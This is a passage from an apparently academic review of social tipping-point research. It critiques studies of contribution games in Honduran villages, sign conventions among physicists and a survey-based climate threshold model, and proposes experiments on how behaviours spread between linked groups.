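Another difficulty is that they define a tipping point as the level of adoption at which growth accelerates fastest. Suppose a piece of news spreads at a rate proportional to F(1 − F), where F is the share of people who have heard it. Hearing it once is enough, so nobody has a threshold in the sense used here. Growth still accelerates fastest when F is about 21%. An estimate between 20% and 30% is therefore weak evidence of a threshold if it comes from the shape of an adoption curve. Varying the number of early adopters, as Centola and colleagues did, gives much better evidence.

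An experiment by Andreoni and colleagues (2021) comes closer to a costly behaviour. According to Everall and colleagues, the researchers set tipping points by changing the penalty for not matching other people or the personal benefit of changing, which correspond to the cost and benefit in the running example. Everall and colleagues cite the experiment as part of the evidence that the distribution of thresholds affects both the speed and the size of a cascade.

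Researchers can also ask people for their thresholds directly. Everall and colleagues reproduce results from Janas and colleagues (2024), who asked 4,086 people in the United States what share of others would have to support affirmative action before they would support it themselves. Participants had a financial incentive to answer truthfully. Many answered that they would support the policy whatever others did, or that they would not support it in any case.

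Answers like these leave little room for tipping. If 40% of people always support a policy and 40% never do, total support can only range from 40% to 60%, however many supporters people see around them. A committed 25% would make no difference if they came from the 40% who already supported the policy.

### Contribution games in Honduras

Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, studied costly behaviour through a contribution game with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Participants played in fixed groups of five without knowing who the other members were. In each of ten rounds, they received 12 lempiras and chose how much to put into a common pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the five. Total payouts ranged from 98 to 290 lempiras, or about two to six days' cash income.

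Players got back only 0.4 lempiras for each lempira they contributed, so contributing lost them 0.6 lempiras whatever the others did. Yet if everyone had contributed everything, each player would have finished the round with 24 lempiras instead of 12. This is Schelling's free-rider case, so the payoffs create no threshold. Any tipping point in the groups must have come from something else, such as a wish to match other people's efforts.

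Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6 over the ten rounds. Papamichalis and colleagues argue that this average combines two lasting paths, one high and one low. They put the tipping point at 5.75 lempiras and the critical share of a village's players who start above it at about 60%.

#### A resting point at 5.75 lempiras

People who gave less than 5.75 lempiras tended to give more in the next round, and people who gave more than that tended to give less. This is the pattern of a stable resting point, not a tipping point. In their theory, Papamichalis and colleagues treat the value as a point that attracts contributions, although they also call it a tipping point. Some of the movement may be chance, because someone who gives an unusually large amount in one round will usually give less in the next even if their habits never change.

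The theory produces two paths by assuming that people dislike giving exactly what the rest of their group gave last time. Contributions first move towards a common level, then split because people do better by giving a different amount. But the estimated dislike is close to zero for about 96% of players, and without it the theory predicts a single stable level and no split.

#### Do players stay on two paths?

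The evidence for two paths therefore has to come from the contributions themselves. After the third round, they form two visible clusters, one at 6 lempiras or below and one above 6. When Papamichalis and colleagues sorted players by their complete histories, two groups fitted the data better than three, four, five or six. A player's choices in the first three rounds also predict quite well whether that player finishes high. Given one player who finishes high and one who finishes low, their early choices are enough to tell which is which about 83% of the time.

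These results are good evidence that people differ in how much they give and that the differences last for a while. It is less clear that players settle permanently on one of two paths. Papamichalis and colleagues fitted a model in which each player has a hidden high or low state and sometimes moves between them. In the main results, players in the high state have a 97.4% chance of staying there from one round to the next, and players in the low state have a 99.1% chance. An appendix reports another two-state fit, with chances of 83.5% and 75.9%.

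With a 97.4% chance of staying in the high state from one round to the next, about 79% of players who begin there never leave it over ten rounds. With an 83.5% chance, only about 20% never leave. The two fits also differ on which state is harder to leave. In the unfiltered data, players crossed between high and low contributions in about 19% of rounds, and 43% of players crossed the 6-lempira line at least twice. Papamichalis and colleagues explain that their model filters out noise, so its states can last longer than the raw choices suggest. That doesn't explain why two versions of the model differ so much.

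#### The village critical share

The critical share comes from comparing villages, which were more likely than not to end with high contributions if more than about 60% of players began by contributing over 5.75 lempiras. Papamichalis and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 55% to 64% for this share, and interpret it as a critical mass that helps cooperation sustain itself.

Individual persistence alone could produce almost the same figure. Across the whole experiment, 69% of players who started high finished high, compared with 18% of those who started low. Suppose these chances apply to everyone, whatever the rest of their village does. If a share s of a village starts high, the expected share that finishes high is

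0.69s + 0.18(1 − s).

This reaches one half when s is about 62%. If a village counts as finishing high when more than half its players finish high, the critical share would fall within the reported range even if players had no influence on one another.

The chance of finishing high would also rise steeply, from about 7% in a village where eight of the 20 players started high to about 74% in one where sixteen did. To show a critical mass, researchers would need to find a steeper curve than this, or show that a player's chances change with the share of other players who start high.

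A village-wide critical mass also had no obvious way to operate, because players saw the results of their own group of five and knew nothing about the other groups in their village. In one analysis, differences between villages account for only about 3% of the unexplained variation in which path people follow, on the usual scale for such models. In another, differences between groups are close to zero after allowing for lasting individual differences and for what the other members gave in the previous round.

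#### How strongly players followed their group

A group can still have a tipping point if players influence one another strongly enough. By the slope test from the first section, their response to the group must be steeper than one-for-one somewhere between the two paths.

Estimates of how much players respond to others' contributions vary widely. In one analysis, players raised their contribution by about 1 lempira when the rest of their group had given 1 lempira more in the previous round. In another they raised it by 0.75 lempira, and in a third by almost nothing. About half of the players were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others had given more, but their estimated response was only about a third of a lempira.

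Even the strongest estimate, a one-for-one response, doesn't imply a tipping point, because it would only keep a group at its current level. Papamichalis and colleagues also tested whether the response was nonlinear and found no strong curvature, so there is little sign of the steep middle section that a tipping point would need. Influence within groups may still preserve an early advantage for several rounds.

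They recommend encouraging well-connected people to contribute early. People with more friends gave slightly more, about 0.03 lempiras per friend. But the players were anonymous, so a contribution from a popular villager looked the same as anyone else's, and the game can't show that popular people are better at persuading others. It also doesn't test Boyd and Richerson's idea that people copy more successful neighbouring groups, because nobody could see how those groups were doing.

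### A sign convention in physics

Published papers can show how a convention is distributed across a real network. In relativity, physicists must choose whether time counts as positive and space as negative, or the reverse. Both choices give the same predictions, but some quantities in the calculations change sign. Physicists have never agreed on one. Gautheron (2025), in *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions*, identified the choice made in 22,500 papers from four research areas.

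Papers with a single author reveal individual preferences because no co-author influenced the choice of convention. Most of these authors kept almost entirely to one convention, even when they wrote for a different research area. Gautheron suggests that the effort of switching helps explain this, because someone who changes convention has to keep track of which signs change. The data fit that explanation but don't measure the effort, and training or habit could make people equally consistent.

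Co-authors tended to share a preference. Weighted by how closely they worked together, about 66% of pairs agreed, compared with 55% if each person had chosen at random in proportion to the popularity of the two conventions. To separate the influence of contacts from that of the wider field, Gautheron used a model from physics in which an author is more likely to prefer the "plus" convention than the "minus" one when

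JW(2p − 1) + B > 0.

Here p is the share of the author's contacts who prefer plus, with closer contacts counting for more, and W is the total weight of those contacts. J is the strength of their influence, and B is the pull of the author's research area towards plus.

Rearranging gives the author's threshold, ½ − B/(2JW). If the research area exerts no pull towards either convention, the threshold is one half. A pull towards plus lowers it, and if B is greater than JW, the author will probably choose plus even if every contact prefers minus. A research area can therefore keep its own convention even if its members don't form a cohesive group.

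A physicist's research area usually influenced their preference more than their contacts did. Contacts outweighed and reversed the area's influence for only about 7% of 2,277 authors (uncertainty range 3% to 15%). Research area alone predicted an author's preference correctly 67.7% of the time, and adding contacts raised this to 70.2%. Co-authors and the authors a physicist cited both seemed to have some influence.

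Research area strongly affects which sign convention physicists use, so inferring thresholds from a map of who has adopted what can mislead. Two neighbouring groups may behave differently because few ties join them or because different behaviours suit them. One convention is more convenient for certain calculations, and textbooks may pass on a field's preference to people who have never worked together. Gautheron compared several explanations and found slightly more support for one in which some physicists copy their first co-author and others take the convention of their field.

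It is also hard to tell influence from choice of contacts, as with smoking in schools. The analysis doesn't track a convention from one research area to the next, so it can't show whether adoption in one area ever caused another to tip.

A paper normally uses one convention, so co-authors who disagree have to make a joint decision. Gautheron found 214 papers whose authors had conflicting preferences, most of them with two authors. The best explanation was usually that one person decided, and in two-author papers this was more often the last author, who tends to be more senior. Reich's model of joint decisions requires every member of the set to gain from switching, but among physicists, a senior author can apparently make the switch for others who would rather not. If that happens in other organisations, persuading leaders may matter more than finding a set of people who all benefit, at least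 for behaviours that leaders can impose.

### A climate model built from surveys

Smith, Wiedermann and colleagues (2025), in *A global threshold model of enabling conditions for social tipping*, used survey and population data to estimate how ready 66 countries are for a rapid increase in climate action. They built on the model in which Wiedermann and colleagues divided people into those certain to act, those who may join and those who never will. If r is the share acting now, the share acting in the next period is

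a + (p − a)F(r),

where a is the share certain to act, p is the share who could ever act, and F(r) is the fraction of possible joiners whose thresholds have been met.

Smith and colleagues estimated p from surveys of concern about climate change. For a, they used the share of people who live on land the sea is likely to cover within a chosen period, up to 2300. They didn't know people's thresholds or numbers of contacts, so for each country they tried 2,000 random combinations, with thresholds from 0 to 1 and an average of up to 100 contacts.

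The result is a score called the tipping potential. Suppose 5% of a country's people are certain to act, 70% could act, and the tipping point is 30%. About 62% of the range from 5% to 70% lies above the tipping point, so this combination scores 0.62. The country's score is the average over all 2,000 combinations. A high score means many of the assumed thresholds would allow wide participation, but it doesn't show that the country's actual threshold is low.

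Scores were high in many countries because concern was high. In China, Indonesia, Japan and Vietnam, where many people live near sea level, the model also gave a relatively high chance that the people certain to act would be enough to start a cascade. In much of South America and Africa, an event or campaign would usually have to bring in more people first. Scores were lower in North America and parts of Europe.

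Smith and colleagues say their model assumes people sacrifice nothing by changing their behaviour. The model draws thresholds from the same range for every country and every action, so it can't distinguish signing a petition from giving up a car. The surveys measure concern, and many concerned people may be unwilling to make sacrifices to change. The study doesn't compare its scores with later behaviour, so it explores the threshold model's implications without testing whether the model is right.

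The model's treatment of groups is another weakness. Smith and colleagues checked their calculation on several kinds of network and found that it failed when the people certain to act were clustered in separate communities. They consider this unlikely to matter much, because rising seas affect long coastlines with many social groups. But coastal residents mostly live near other coastal residents. If their ties are also mostly local, the behaviour could stay on the coast, as it did in East.

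### Untested predictions about linked groups

Some studies vary or record who knows whom. Everall and colleagues cite an experiment by Centola (2011) in which a health innovation spread better through networks that linked similar people than through unstructured ones. They also cite research that followed 12,067 people over 32 years, in which smoking passed easily between spouses but obesity and happiness did not. These results suggest that the best network for spreading a behaviour depends on the behaviour, but they don't show what happens to a second group after the first has tipped.

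A simple extension of the naming experiment could test whether one group's switch spreads to another. A group that has fully adopted the new name should affect its neighbours much as confederates do, because its members keep using that name when they meet outsiders. If a committed quarter can tip a group, a second group should switch once about a quarter of its encounters are with the first. Those encounters would also push the first group back towards the old name, so the researchers would have to leave enough confederates there to keep the new name in use. None of these studies has run this test or varied μ, the cross-group share, while keeping everything else the same.

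Varying μ would also test the prediction that, with a limited number of early adopters in one group, a behaviour reaches everyone only when μ is in a middle range. Researchers could then move some of the early adopters to the second group, keeping the total the same, to test whether an uneven split can work best, as the models predict.

To test the effect of switching costs, researchers could charge participants each time they changed the name they used. They could add confederates who use a new name until the group tipped, then gradually replace them with people who use the old one. If the two-threshold model is right, the group should return to the old name at a lower level of adoption than the level at which it first switched. Without the charge, the gap between the two levels should be smaller, but it might not disappear, because people who remember past partners are slow to switch in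 either direction.

To study joint decisions, researchers could let members of some groups agree to switch together, while members of other groups decide one at a time. By also varying the cost and the number of ties between groups, they could test Reich's prediction that inward-looking groups do better when the threshold is high and worse when it is low.

Field researchers would learn more by measuring people's thresholds and ties before a behaviour arrives. Otherwise, when a village doesn't follow its neighbour, they can't easily tell whether its people had too few outside contacts, faced higher costs or simply preferred the old behaviour. They would also have to keep watching after the first village tipped because, in the models, the next village may follow only after a long delay.
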